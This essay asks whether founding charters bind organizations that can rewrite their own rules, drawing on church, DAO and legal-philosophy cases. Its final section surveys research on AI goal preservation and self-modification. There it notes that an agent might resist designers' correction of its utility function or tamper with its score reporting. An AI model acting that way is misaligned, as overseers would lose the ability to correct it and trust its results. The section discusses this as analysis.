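# Does a founding charter still bind an organization that has rewritten its own rules?

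## What it means for a founding charter to bind an organization

A founding charter sets out an organization's purpose, powers and basic rules. Companies, churches, charities and online groups all have one, though the name varies. Founders usually want parts of it to outlast them, yet most charters also include a procedure for later members to change the text. The founders' wishes and the procedure conflict when members use it to remove what the founders cared about most. Courts have dealt with this conflict in church disputes since the early nineteenth century, and it has come up again with blockchain projects and with OpenAI, the AI company that began as a nonprofit.

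The Free Church of Scotland is a well-documented case. Its founders left the established Church of Scotland in 1843 over lay patronage, the right of local patrons to choose ministers. They still believed that the state should recognize and support religion, a view known as the Establishment Principle. Cranmer, in *Christian Doctrine and Judicial Review*, quotes Thomas Chalmers telling the new church's first assembly that they were leaving a corrupted establishment but "would rejoice in returning to a pure one". The founders also held firmly to the Westminster Confession, a Calvinist statement of faith from 1646.

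By the 1870s many members had lost interest in the principle, and a majority wanted to unite with the United Presbyterian Church, which had always opposed state churches. The Barrier Act, a church law of 1697, required a majority of presbyteries, the church's regional governing bodies, to consent to any change in its constitution. An act loosening the church's commitment to the Confession went through that procedure in 1892 and 1893, and the General Assembly voted for the union in 1900. When the minority tried to go on meeting as the true Free Church, they found the gates of the Assembly Hall locked and guarded by two policemen.

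The minority sued for the property, arguing that donors had given the money in trust for a church with particular doctrines, which the united church no longer held. They lost twice in the Scottish courts, but in 1904 the House of Lords, then the final court of appeal, ruled for them by five votes to two. Lord Halsbury, who led the majority, accepted that people may change their religious beliefs, but held that when donors leave money for an object "their successors have no right to change the object endowed". The unionists answered that they had followed the Barrier Act. Lord Davey replied that it was "a procedure Act, and not an enabling Act", meaning that it governed how the assembly used its existing powers and gave it no new ones. The ruling gave about thirty dissenting congregations the property of the whole church.

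Lord Macnaghten, dissenting, asked whether the church had been "incapable of all growth and development" from the start, and concluded that it had inherited a power to revise its own doctrinal formulas. Lord Lindley, also dissenting, pointed to a model trust deed, adopted by the assembly in 1851, that mentioned future union with other Christian bodies. No judge denied that the founding documents mattered, but they disagreed about whether the church's power to change its rules extended to its purpose. The Spectator's *The Decision Against the United Free Church of Scotland* (1904) concluded that a church may not alter its creed, even if a majority wants to, unless its deed clearly reserves the power to do so.

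### Charters and amendment rules

A founding constraint is a rule or purpose in the original charter that the founders meant to outlast later decisions. The Free Church minority regarded both the Establishment Principle and the Confession as founding constraints. An amendment rule fixes who may change the charter and how. The unionists considered the Barrier Act a complete amendment rule, but Lord Davey thought it settled only how changes were to be made.

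Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than ordinary rules, or forbidding any change to it. A club might let a bare majority of members set the yearly fee but require three quarters to change the club's purpose. The rule for amending a charter is normally part of the charter, which raises an old puzzle about whether that rule can lawfully be used to change itself.

### Companies, DAOs and agent organizations

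A company's charter is a public filing. In Delaware, where many large American companies register, it is the certificate of incorporation that the founders file with the state. The certificate gives the company's name, its purpose and the shares it may issue, and the company legally exists once it is filed. British companies keep most of the equivalent rules in their articles of association. Shareholders vote on changes, usually with one vote per share.

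A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is an online group that manages its funds and rules through smart contracts, usually under its voters' control. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep synchronized without a central administrator. The program runs as written when someone triggers it. The Law Commission's *Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs)* (2024), a study for the British government, describes the typical logic as "if X occurs, then execute step Y". Despite its name, a smart contract is not in itself a legal contract.

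Members of a DAO usually hold governance tokens, tradable digital units that carry votes. Holders with more tokens generally have more say, so Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, likens most DAOs to public companies and their members to shareholders. The Law Commission notes that a token vote may change a DAO's purpose or rules, as far as the existing rules allow. In some DAOs, the code then carries out the result automatically. In others, people vote on a website or in a chat group and a developer has to update the code afterwards, so the vote takes effect only as far as the people with access to the code choose to implement it.

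Most decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) are less decentralized and autonomous than their name suggests. *Decentralized Organizations* (Gandorfer, 2025) concludes that both qualities are more aspiration than fact. The Law Commission likewise found that in many DAOs a central group, often the original developers, keeps considerable control.

The term agent organization covers companies, DAOs and groups of AI programs. In each, many separate decision-makers act as one body under shared rules that the body may be able to rewrite. Churches and charities fall outside the term, but they have faced the same problem for longer, and their cases are often clearer.

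ENS DAO governs the Ethereum Name Service, which lets people own readable names on the Ethereum blockchain. The first of its constitution's five articles reads "Name ownership shall not be infringed". The last allows any change to the constitution by a two-thirds majority, if at least 1% of all tokens are voted. The guarantee about names has no extra protection, so at minimum turnout, holders of about 0.67% of all tokens could delete it.

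*The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* governs a family of blockchains built on top of Ethereum, and it separates constitutional proposals from ordinary ones. Both kinds pass if more tokens are cast for than against, but constitutional proposals need a higher quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid vote. The quorum for an ordinary proposal is 40% of the tokens that holders have assigned to active voting, with a floor of 100 million and a ceiling of 300 million. For a constitutional one it is 50%, with a floor of 150 million and a ceiling of 450 million. A constitutional change also typically takes at least 42 days from first poll to execution, compared with 27 for an ordinary decision. These rules entrench the constitution through turnout and delay, without requiring a larger majority.

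### Three senses of "bind"

Saying that a charter binds an organization can mean that a court will treat a contrary act as legally void. It can also mean that something prevents the act, such as a lock or a program that rejects the instruction, or that the members ought to comply, whether or not anyone could make them. These often occur together, and people conflate them in argument, but each can hold without the others.

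Suppose an old sailing club's charter allows only men to serve as treasurer, and the country's courts would still enforce that clause. If the members elect a woman, her election is legally void. But they can still hand her the chequebook, and few people would say they ought to have chosen someone else.

Suppose six friends keep their savings in a smart contract that pays out at most 100 coins a month. They had agreed on 1,000, but whoever typed the limit left off a zero. One month they all want to withdraw 500, and the program rejects the withdrawal. No law forbids the payment and nobody has a duty to honour a typing error, so the limit holds only because the code blocks anything above it.

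Suppose four students start a free tutoring group and tell parents that they will never charge. They register and sign nothing, and no court would enforce the promise. If they begin charging the next year, the payments will be legally valid, but the students will still have broken a promise that families relied on.

Norton Rose Fulbright's *Legal analysis of the governed blockchain*, a law firm's study of constitutions for blockchains, sorts their force in a similar way: such a constitution takes effect automatically as a smart contract, has the community's support, and can be enforced in the courts. The match is close but not exact, because community support is a fact about how people behave, and a duty can survive its loss. The students would owe the parents just as much if all four had stopped caring. The study also found it far from straightforward to say how far a blockchain constitution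 is legally binding or who could enforce it.

The Arbitrum DAO constitution states near its start that smart contracts will directly enforce only some of its rules, but also that "All rules are equally binding." The rules can be equally binding in the sense that members ought to follow all of them, and perhaps in the sense that a court would uphold them all. They cannot be equally binding in the technical sense, because code enforces only some of them.

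Code can enforce only some parts of a charter. *The Constitutions of Web3* (Tan, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2024) studied 25 DAO constitutions and compared what text and code can each do. A written constitution relies on some other mechanism to enforce its rules, while a smart contract can enforce them itself. If the code requires five keys to approve a proposal, a proposal with four fails automatically. But a program has to be able to check the condition, so Tan and colleagues judge smart contracts promising for enforcing rights, such as the right to vote or to withdraw one's assets, and poor at capturing values and goals. Arbitrum's charter, for example, lists "socially inclusive" among its guiding values, and it is hard to see how code could reject a proposal for not being socially inclusive. This is a problem for founders because the purpose is often the part of the charter they most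 want to protect.

In the Free Church case, practical control and legal right were at first on different sides. In 1900 the unionists had the keys and locked the minority out. Four years later the minority won in law, and the united church had to leave its college building in Edinburgh on 29 September 1904, according to the University of Edinburgh's *New College in Exile*. But a few dozen congregations could not sensibly hold the property of a national church, so in 1905 Parliament passed an act that set up a commission to divide it fairly. The founders' terms had bound the majority in law for about a year before Parliament changed the law.

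### Three ways to lose a founding constraint

The most visible way to change a charter is open amendment, in which members change the text under its amendment rule and anyone can compare the old and new versions. *AIP-582*, by BoredApeG, Hazel and colleagues, proposed replacing the two founding documents of ApeCoin DAO, a group of token holders that grew up around the Bored Ape Yacht Club collection of digital art, with a constitution modelled on Arbitrum's. The DAO adopted the proposal. The change removed a safeguard, an elected council's review of every proposal before it could go to a vote. It also introduced a new amendment rule, with a quorum of 3.5% of eligible tokens for constitutional changes and 2.5% for others.

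Replacement leaves the founding text unchanged but substitutes a new organization that the text does not govern. The *ApeCoin DAO Handbook* described ApeCoin as a token "controlled and built on by the community". In June 2025 the holders voted on ApeCoin DAO's *AIP-596*, which dissolved the DAO, ended all of the token holders' governance rights, and transferred the remaining assets to ApeCo, a new entity set up by the company Yuga Labs. Nobody had to delete the words about community control, because the body they described ceased to exist. The proposal won 99.7% of the votes cast, but holders voted with less than 5% of the one billion coins reported in Fortune's *Bored Apes new ApeCoin puts NFTs power problem on display* (2022).

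Entrenching a single clause does little to stop a majority from moving the organization's assets to a body with a different charter. To prevent that, the charter would also have to restrict dissolution and the transfer of assets. AIP-596 was itself entrenched by a waiver of any ability to amend or revoke it, though it is unclear who could have done either once the DAO had dissolved.

A constraint can also fail because people disregard it, even if its text never changes. In October 2026 Abracadabra, a DAO behind a failed dollar-pegged currency, voted to shut down. Harrison (2026) reports in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* that the voting site had a fixed quorum of 3 billion tokens. According to the proposal, only a little over 1 billion tokens existed, so no vote could succeed, and the former team members who held the keys to change the setting could not be reached. The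 proposal therefore declared a lower quorum of about 300 million in its own text. Two addresses voted. One belonged to the proposal's author, and the other, labeled as the project's own treasury, supplied 296 million of the 396 million votes. The organizers treated the proposal as passed, although the site marked it "rejected".

The organizers had a fair point that a quorum larger than the whole supply would paralyse the organization, so their action was not simply lawless. But they had no valid way to change the quorum, and the treasury's votes alone could nearly satisfy the rule they replaced it with. The coded quorum did not stop anyone from acting either, because it controlled only what the voting site displayed.

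An organization can also disregard its charter in less obvious ways that are harder to prove. The Free Church's act of 1892 left the text of the Westminster Confession unchanged, but declared that the church did not regard it as teaching that God destines some people to death irrespective of their own sin. Cranmer finds the Confession "totally unequivocal" in teaching exactly that. On this reading, the church abandoned a founding constraint while claiming to interpret it, whereas on Lord Macnaghten's view, it was a living church working out what its own standards meant. Lord Halsbury held that the two churches still disagreed and had only made their formulas elastic enough for both to sign.

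## Whether an amendment rule can lawfully change itself

The Free Church judges disagreed about whether an amendment rule applied to the church's purpose. Members can also use an amendment rule to change the rule itself. Suppose a housing cooperative has 120 members, and its charter says that an amendment is valid if and only if at least two thirds of them (80 people) vote for it. Someone proposes raising the requirement to three quarters (90 people), and 84 members vote in favour. Most people would say that the cooperative now has a three-quarters rule, even though 84 votes would not have been enough under that rule.

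The Danish jurist and logician Alf Ross denied that an amendment rule could produce its own replacement. He raised the puzzle in a 1958 book and gave the full argument in the journal *Mind* in 1969. If Ross was right, members can never use the founders' voting threshold to change that threshold. If he was wrong, a large enough majority can lower a high threshold once, and a smaller majority can then remove whatever the old threshold protected.

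### Ross's argument line by line

Peter Suber, an American philosopher, replied to Ross at book length in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). One of its chapters, Suber's *Self-Application*, lays out Ross's reasoning as a deduction. For the cooperative it runs like this:

1. A change to the charter is valid if, and only if, at least two thirds of the members vote for it.
2. At least two thirds of the members have voted for a new rule, which makes a change valid if, and only if, at least three quarters vote for it.
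3. Therefore the new rule is valid: a change to the charter is valid if, and only if, at least three quarters of the members vote for it.

Line 1 is the existing rule, and line 2 is a fact that the secretary can certify. Suppose that next year 84 members vote to allow subletting. That change is valid under line 1 but invalid under line 3. A conclusion that contradicts consistent premises cannot follow from them, so the deduction fails. Ross believed that a new rule becomes law only through a sound deduction from an existing one, so on his view the old rule has not made the new one law.

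Lowering the threshold produces the same clash, as does almost any substantive change. Whether the clash is a contradiction depends partly on the test. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, describes a strict test, under which two rules conflict whenever one permits what the other forbids, and a looser one, under which they conflict only if nobody could comply with both. Members who want an amendment can comply with both of the cooperative's rules by always collecting 90 votes, so the looser test might allow the lower threshold. Most attempts to give up a power permanently would still fail that test, and Suber concludes that neither test can explain the changes that legislatures and voters have made.

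Ross's argument matters most for an amendment rule with no higher rule above it. A cooperative's charter normally sits under a statute, which can authorize a change to the amendment rule, so the rule need not authorize its own replacement. But the same problem then arises for the rule for changing statutes, and after that for the constitution. Suber's *The Dilemma* identifies three possibilities: the hierarchy stops at a rule that nobody can change, continues through an endless series of higher rules, or stops at a rule that changes itself. The problem arises sooner for a DAO that has never registered anywhere than for a company, because there may be no statute governing how the DAO amends its rules.

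A charter with two amendment procedures can partly avoid the problem of a rule changing itself. If the cooperative could amend its charter either at a general meeting or by postal ballot, it could use the meeting to change the rules for the ballot and the ballot to change the rules for the meeting, so neither rule would apply to itself. Suber calls this the see-saw method and doubts that it could achieve every result members might want. Few real amendment rules have changed this way.

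### An unwritten rule above the charter

Ross held that the cooperative's vote could still change the rule, but that the new rule gets its authority from an unwritten basic norm above the written rules. This norm requires people to obey the existing authority "until this authority itself points out a successor", then to obey the successor until it names another, and so on indefinitely. The cooperative's members must therefore follow the two-thirds majority until it names a replacement, and then follow the three-quarters majority. Because the deduction now starts from the basic norm instead of the two-thirds rule, it no longer leads to a contradiction.

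Ross's solution requires a basic norm that nobody can ever change. If people could amend it, another rule would have to authorize the amendment, and the same puzzle would arise for that rule. Nobody enacted the basic norm either, and Suber objects in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change* that the only reason to believe in it is that Ross's theory needs it. A gap in a theory is not evidence that a law exists, though it may be a good reason to pass one. The philosopher Norbert Hoerster added that a nation might replace its amendment rule every generation for a hundred generations without ever thinking of Ross's norm. It would be strange to say that the norm had governed the nation all along.

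Even if the basic norm exists, founders gain little from it, because it determines whom to obey but not what the organization is for. The cooperative could follow the norm through a dozen changes of authority and still change its purpose entirely, for example by becoming a hotel.

### Hart's replies

Ross had another argument, which would rule out even trivial changes. He claimed that a rule can apply to itself only by referring to itself, and that sentences that refer to themselves have no meaning. In "This very statement is false", the words "this very statement" stand for the whole sentence. Replacing those words with the whole sentence introduces them again, so the substitution never ends.

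The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart answered the 1958 version of the puzzle in a 1964 essay. He called the endless substitution an "asymptotic stutter", but pointed out that it rarely arises in legal clauses. A clause such as "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" refers to other provisions as well as to itself, so readers already know what it is about when they reach the reference to itself. The cooperative's rule covers every clause in the charter, and it makes sense whether or not it also covers itself. Ross later narrowed his ban to sentences that refer only to themselves. Ratti (2019) reports in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law* that philosophers have almost entirely rejected the ban on all self-reference.

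To answer the remaining charge of contradiction, Hart argued that the old and new rules apply at different times: "the original procedure is to be used until it is replaced by the new". The cooperative needs 80 votes until the evening of the meeting and 90 from then on, so nobody has to follow both rules at once. Hoerster and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave similar answers to the 1969 version.

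Ross replied that this confuses two kinds of contradiction. Repealing the old rule ends a conflict between laws in force, but it does not make the two statements consistent. Logical consistency does not depend on dates, and the new rule displaces the old one because their contents clash. Suber, in *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, thinks Ross wins this exchange on his own terms.

The victory looks narrow, though, because "eighty votes until 3 May" and "ninety votes from 3 May" are consistent statements. Ross considered a rule that declared itself valid only until it was changed through its own procedure, and insisted that the contradiction remained. But Suber concedes that a logic that tracks dates would probably remove it. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) also attributes the problem to the logic. It argues that basic formal logic cannot represent a rule that refers to itself,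 while in legal practice such a rule is a way of dealing with change over time.

The dates don't explain what keeps the new rule valid once the two-thirds rule is gone. The legal philosopher John Finnis used the term "transtemporal validation" for the supposed answer, that a repealed rule continues to support what it authorized while it was in force. Ross thought this was impossible because a conclusion is no longer proved once a premise is withdrawn. Some legal arrangements do work as he expected, such as a court that usually closes if the legislature repeals the statute that set it up. But a marriage remains valid after the office that registered it is abolished. The French legal philosopher Michel Virally held that a written rule becomes valid once and for all when someone makes it, so the rule that authorized it need not stay in force. If he was right, Hart's answer is enough for the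 cooperative.

Ratti raises a more practical objection to the time-based reply, whose main defender in his article is Eugenio Bulygin. Bulygin treated the constitution before and after the change as two "momentary constitutions", each with its own amendment rule. Ratti answers that this assumes the new rule replaces the old one. It does so only if the legal order gives later rules priority over earlier ones, or if the new text expressly repeals the old. Otherwise the cooperative may have two amendment rules in force at once. A careful resolution would therefore expressly replace the two-thirds rule with the three-quarters rule.

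### Validity by inference and validity by acceptance

Suber himself drops the assumption that law works by deduction. He calls Ross's picture the inference model, in which a rule is valid only if it follows logically from an earlier valid rule. Applied without exceptions, the model would rule out all law, not just self-amendment, because every valid rule would need an infinite series of earlier rules behind it, and no country's law has such a series.

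Under the acceptance model, which Suber develops from Hart's book *The Concept of Law* (1961), the authority of law ultimately rests on the people who live under it and the officials who apply it. Business partners who sign a contract that forbids changes can still agree to change it, including that clause, because their agreement gave the contract its force. Similarly, the three-quarters rule can be valid because the cooperative's members and officers treat it as valid. As Suber notes in *Hart's Theory of Acceptance*, Hart's theory removes the puzzle only if acceptance really can turn a new amendment rule into law. In that case, a logical objection would not make the rule invalid.

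Suber also counted 47 of the 50 American states that had changed the amendment clause of their own constitution, many of them more than once. No court had struck down such a change, and no losing party had complained of a contradiction. This is good evidence that American lawyers regard self-amendment as lawful, but weaker evidence that it is logically consistent, since nobody had asked a court to rule on that point. Ross could also reply that the states were following his basic norm without knowing it. The amendment clause of the federal Constitution has never been formally amended.

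Suber places a procedural model between these two. Under it, a change is valid if people followed a valid procedure, whatever the result implies about that procedure. Courts sometimes work this way. A court may have power over a case only because the defendant supposedly lives in its district. If it then finds that the defendant lives elsewhere, that ruling stands even though it undermines the court's right to make it. Under this model, the cooperative's 84 votes are enough because it needed 80.

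The procedural and acceptance models lead to different results when an organization ignores its own rules. The Abracadabra vote failed under the quorum on the voting site, so under the procedural model it changed nothing. Under the acceptance model, it could become valid later if everyone concerned went along with it. Hart said of courts that settle the limits of their own power, "all that succeeds is success". Suber admits that the acceptance model blurs the line between law and history, and that people sometimes accept rules out of ignorance or fear.

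For an organization inside a state, it is also unclear whose acceptance counts. Suber's theory concerns whole legal systems, where the people and their officials make the final decision. The members of a cooperative or a company share that power with judges and legislators outside it. Most of the Free Church, for example, accepted the union of 1900, yet the united church still lost its property in court.

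### Nomic, a game whose moves change its rules

In 1982, Suber invented a game to illustrate the thesis that an amendment rule may authorize its own amendment, as he explains in *A Game of Self-Amendment*. Douglas Hofstadter published the game that June in his *Scientific American* column. On each turn, a player proposes a rule change, everyone votes on it, and the player throws a die for points. The scoring is deliberately dull so that players will soon vote to replace it.

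The game *Nomic* starts with 29 rules. Thirteen are "mutable", so players can amend them directly. At first this takes a unanimous vote, but after everyone has had two turns, a simple majority is enough, unless players have changed the voting rule. The other sixteen are called "immutable", but players can make any of them mutable by a unanimous vote and then amend it like any other. This is a small-scale version of two-step repeal. Rule 115 allows even changes that "amend or repeal their own authority".

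When five players have reached the simple-majority stage, three of them can vote to require four votes for future changes, as the cooperative did. Those three then cannot undo the change without a fourth vote. The players can continue the game without resolving Ross's puzzle.

Making an immutable rule mutable requires a unanimous vote, so any player can block it. Once the rule is mutable, however, an ordinary majority can rewrite it. A player who agrees to make a rule mutable for one modest improvement therefore loses the power to stop a much larger change. The unanimity requirement is itself an immutable rule, so an ordinary majority cannot rewrite it directly, but players can change it in the same two steps.

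Suber even included a written rule that players must obey the rules. A German philosopher wrote to him that this rule, at least, belonged in a truly unchangeable shell around the game. Suber replied that he had included it so that players could amend it, and that if they did, "they deserve what they get". The philosopher's shell resembles Ross's basic norm. Written rules can settle little here, because players who repealed the duty to obey would still need some shared understanding of what they were doing.

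Nomic shows that a group can run for a long time on rules that cover their own amendment. According to Suber, games of Nomic have gone through revolutions, coups and the return of popular rule. *The Full Logical Ruleset* (2025) of Agora, a long-running online game, lists 143 rules in force, and the game's proposal numbers have passed 9,000. Under one rule, the game is "ossified" if, roughly, no reasonable combination of players' actions could bring about whatever rule changes they wanted. Founders of organizations usually worry instead that their rules will be too easy to change.

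The game has limits as evidence against Ross. Suber himself suggests that the inference model may fit a game better than a country, since nearly all of a game's rules are explicit. He also notes that people choose to play, so a game's rules plausibly rest on the players' agreement. Many organizations resemble games in having mostly explicit rules and members who chose to join.

### Founding constraints and the identity of the organization

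Ross's argument would stop members from using the two-thirds rule to change itself, but 80 members could still vote to delete the cooperative's commitment to affordable rents. If Ross's basic norm is added, they can replace the threshold too. On Hart's account of the timing, a founding constraint binds members until they validly replace it.

Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. Holders of a "continuing" power can do anything except give it up, so every generation of members has as much of it as the last. Holders of a "self-embracing" power can also limit it forever, which leaves less for later members. Founders would need a self-embracing power to make a constraint permanent, and they would use it up in doing so. British lawyers have argued along these lines about whether Parliament could permanently abolish the House of Lords.

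Suber doubts that anyone can use up the power to amend. If later generations decide that earlier ones could not bind them, and officials accept this, the "immutable" rule no longer binds. He calls such rules contingently immutable because they may last forever, but only if nobody ever gathers enough support to remove them. On this view, founders who want a purpose to survive have to keep persuading people of it, since wording alone cannot preserve it. Legal devices can still make removal slower and harder, as constitutions with unamendable clauses attempt to do.

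Suber argues that a game or a state keeps its identity as long as every change is "the product of existing rules properly applied". By that test, the cooperative is the same body after the vote, and would remain so even if a hundred lawful amendments removed every word the founders wrote. Sachs, in *Originalism as a Theory of Legal Change*, starts from a related assumption about the American Constitution: the founders' law is still the law today, together with any lawful changes made since.

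Ratti reaches the opposite conclusion about legal orders. Before the vote, any 80 members of the cooperative held the highest authority, and afterwards any 90 did. If the old amendment rule did not apply to itself, nothing authorized the change, so it was unlawful. If the rule did apply to itself, the highest authority handed its position to a different one, so it was not really the highest. Ratti argues that a new legal order begins in both cases. A clause on affordable rents that survived the vote word for word would then bind members because the new order had kept it, and no longer because the founders had adopted it.

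This is a break in a technical sense. The cooperative would still owe its mortgage after the voting threshold moved from 80 to 90, and its tenants would keep their leases. But the break exposes a weakness in Suber's test, which depends only on how each change came about. Under that test, the hotel would count as the same organization.

The legal theorist Nikolas Roos took it as self-evident that any system must have a core of rules that do not change. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* dismisses this as a practical preference against change, and the claim does look too strong if it covers every legal system. It is more plausible for an organization that holds money for a purpose. The majority in the Free Church case reasoned in much the same way when it looked beyond the assembly's procedure to the donors' purpose. A bank that lent to the cooperative needs only an unbroken line of lawful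 changes to know who owes the debt, but someone who left it a house to be let at affordable rents would want to know whether it still charges those rents.

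## Whether agents and groups have reason to keep their original goals

Even if Ross was wrong and an amendment rule can lawfully change itself, members still need a reason to use it against the founders' purpose. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that a rational agent normally has no reason to change its goals, and would protect them even if it were free to rewrite them. By an agent they mean anything that chooses actions to bring about a result, such as a person or a chess program. If the same were true of organizations, founders could leave the amendment rule loose and rely on later members to keep the purpose.

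### Why an agent would protect its goals

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies, including protecting their goals, unless something explicitly counteracts them. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions still pursue it, so changing the goal is usually a poor way to achieve it. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot. If someone tried to change its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, so that it also played checkers, the robot would resist because it would then play less chess.

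Whether an agent has reason to keep its original goal depends on the standard it uses to compare goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines an AI that maximizes paperclips and is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Because it has not switched yet, it can only judge the options by how many paperclips each will produce, and keeping the old goal will nearly always produce more. People reason in a similar way. A doctor who cares about her patients would refuse a pill that made her care only about money, even though she would be glad afterwards to have taken it.

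The philosophers Müller and Cannon objected that an AI with superhuman intelligence could also reason about ethics, and might then revise its goals. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors similarly asked Häggström why an AI whose goal was to make paperclips could not see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if the AI switched goals for this reason, its real goal had always been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier.

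This answer makes the argument partly true by definition, because any change of goal can then count as evidence that the original goal was different. Lord Macnaghten reasoned similarly in the Free Church case when he treated the power to revise doctrine as part of the church's original character. Someone who redescribes the goal after every change cannot use the argument to predict whether a change will happen. Häggström also suggests that people change their goals more easily than such an AI would, because they do not clearly know their final goals. Many founding charters are just as unclear about an organization's final goals.

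Even a perfectly clear goal can give an agent reason to abandon it. Omohundro's examples include a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Häggström describes a more powerful AI that can read the paperclip maximizer's code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximizer obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips; otherwise, it will destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it comes across. Obeying produces more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal.

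### Three kinds of self-modifying agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, expressed Omohundro's argument mathematically and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. At each step in their model, an agent acts in the world and chooses the policy it will follow next, which is a complete plan for what to do in any situation. It can rewrite the policy directly or change it indirectly by rewriting its utility function, with no limits on what it can rewrite.

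Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that resets its utility function, so that every outcome scores 1, the maximum. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores future outcomes with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores them with its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its moves whatever it does to itself.
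- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but takes into account that the new policy will choose its later moves.

Suppose that good play earns 0.6 per step, that careless play earns 0.1, and that each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Good play forever is then worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. An agent that no longer cares about winning will play carelessly from the next step on. The three agents value the two options as follows:

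| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of resetting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Resets it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent expects the maximum value of 1 at every step. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from the current move and only 0.1 from each later one.

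In slightly simplified notation, the realistic agent values an action like this:

Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ · V(h′, π′) ], where V(h′, π′) = Q(h′, π′(h′))

- h is the history so far: everything the agent has done and observed.
- a is the action, which combines a move in the world with the choice of a next policy, π′.
- h′ is the history one step later, after the environment has responded.
- u is the agent's current utility function, which gives each history a score from 0 to 1.
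- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less (0.9 in the chess example).
- E is the average over the environment's possible responses, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are.
- V is the value of continuing from h′ under the new policy. To find it, the agent works out which action π′ would choose at h′, written π′(h′), and applies the first formula to that action.

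The utility function u stays the same throughout the calculation, while the new policy π′ chooses the later actions. A hedonistic agent would instead calculate with its future utility function, and an ignorant agent would calculate with its old policy.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if an agent starts with a policy that maximizes this value, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. It may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but not in ways that reduce this value. They admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since the formula already measures what the designers want. Their less obvious result is that all the optimal policies are safe in this way, whereas Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one of them was.

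The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the agent optimizes perfectly, that it knows which of its actions will modify it, and that nobody else changes its goals. Everitt and colleagues also assume "modification independence", meaning that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about the environment depend on the modifications. Under this assumption, the world can respond to what the agent does but not to changes in its code. Häggström's ultimatum breaks the assumption because the stronger AI reads the code and rewards the change. The theorem does not cover the exceptions, so they do not contradict it.

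The theorem also doesn't show that the original goal is a good one. If the designers specified the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct that function. The chess agent might also tamper with the program that reports the result, since that would raise its score without changing its goal.

### Small errors in a self-modifying agent

No real agent optimizes perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the same model but gives the agent small flaws. In this version, errors in choosing actions can do far more damage over time than errors in knowledge.

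An agent with imperfect optimization knows its goal, but its plan at the start may fall short of the best one by up to a small amount ε. If it can rewrite itself, its later policy may do worse than its original one. From step t onward, the expected loss can be as large as

ε / γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1 / (1 − γ).

The maximum loss is everything an agent could earn from that step on. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 1 at step 23 and the maximum of 10 by step 45.

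The possible loss grows exponentially because of discounting. When planning, the agent multiplies the value of anything that happens at step 45 by 0.9 forty-four times, or by less than 0.01 in total. Losing everything from then on therefore looks like a loss of less than 0.1, which is within the error the agent allows. Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. A cooperative could make a similar mistake by lowering its amendment threshold to get an urgent repair approved, if nobody at the meeting gave much weight to the people who would be tenants forty years later.

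Errors in knowledge have a different effect. Tětek and colleagues considered agents that optimize perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, inaccurate beliefs about the world, or too strong a preference for the near future. If the utility function is wrong by up to ε per step, the agent loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ), however long it runs. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the maximum loss is 0.2 at both step 1 and step 1,000. The loss stays within this limit because the agent protects its slightly wrong goal as carefully as it would have protected the right one.

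These figures are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues constructed agents that come close to the exponential limit, but they do not claim that most agents would. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent, so their results don't account for the protection that some organizations get from auditors or courts.

### Trusting a successor

A realistic agent has to judge what its successor will do. This is easy if the successor is a copy with one line changed, but much harder if the successor is more capable, because an agent that could predict all of its successor's decisions would already be as capable. In that case, the agent has to trust the successor on general grounds.

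Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that build a successor only after proving that it will serve their goal. They called such agents "tiling" because each one approves another much like itself, and the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The natural argument for approving a successor is:

1. The successor acts only when it has proved that the action serves the goal.
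2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore the successor's actions serve the goal.

Line 2 is the difficult step. If the successor reasons from the same axioms as the agent, the agent has to prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 rules this out. Roughly, a consistent system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The agent can prove line 2 for a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could then approve only an even weaker one, so each generation would lose some power to reason. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle and found only partial ways around it.

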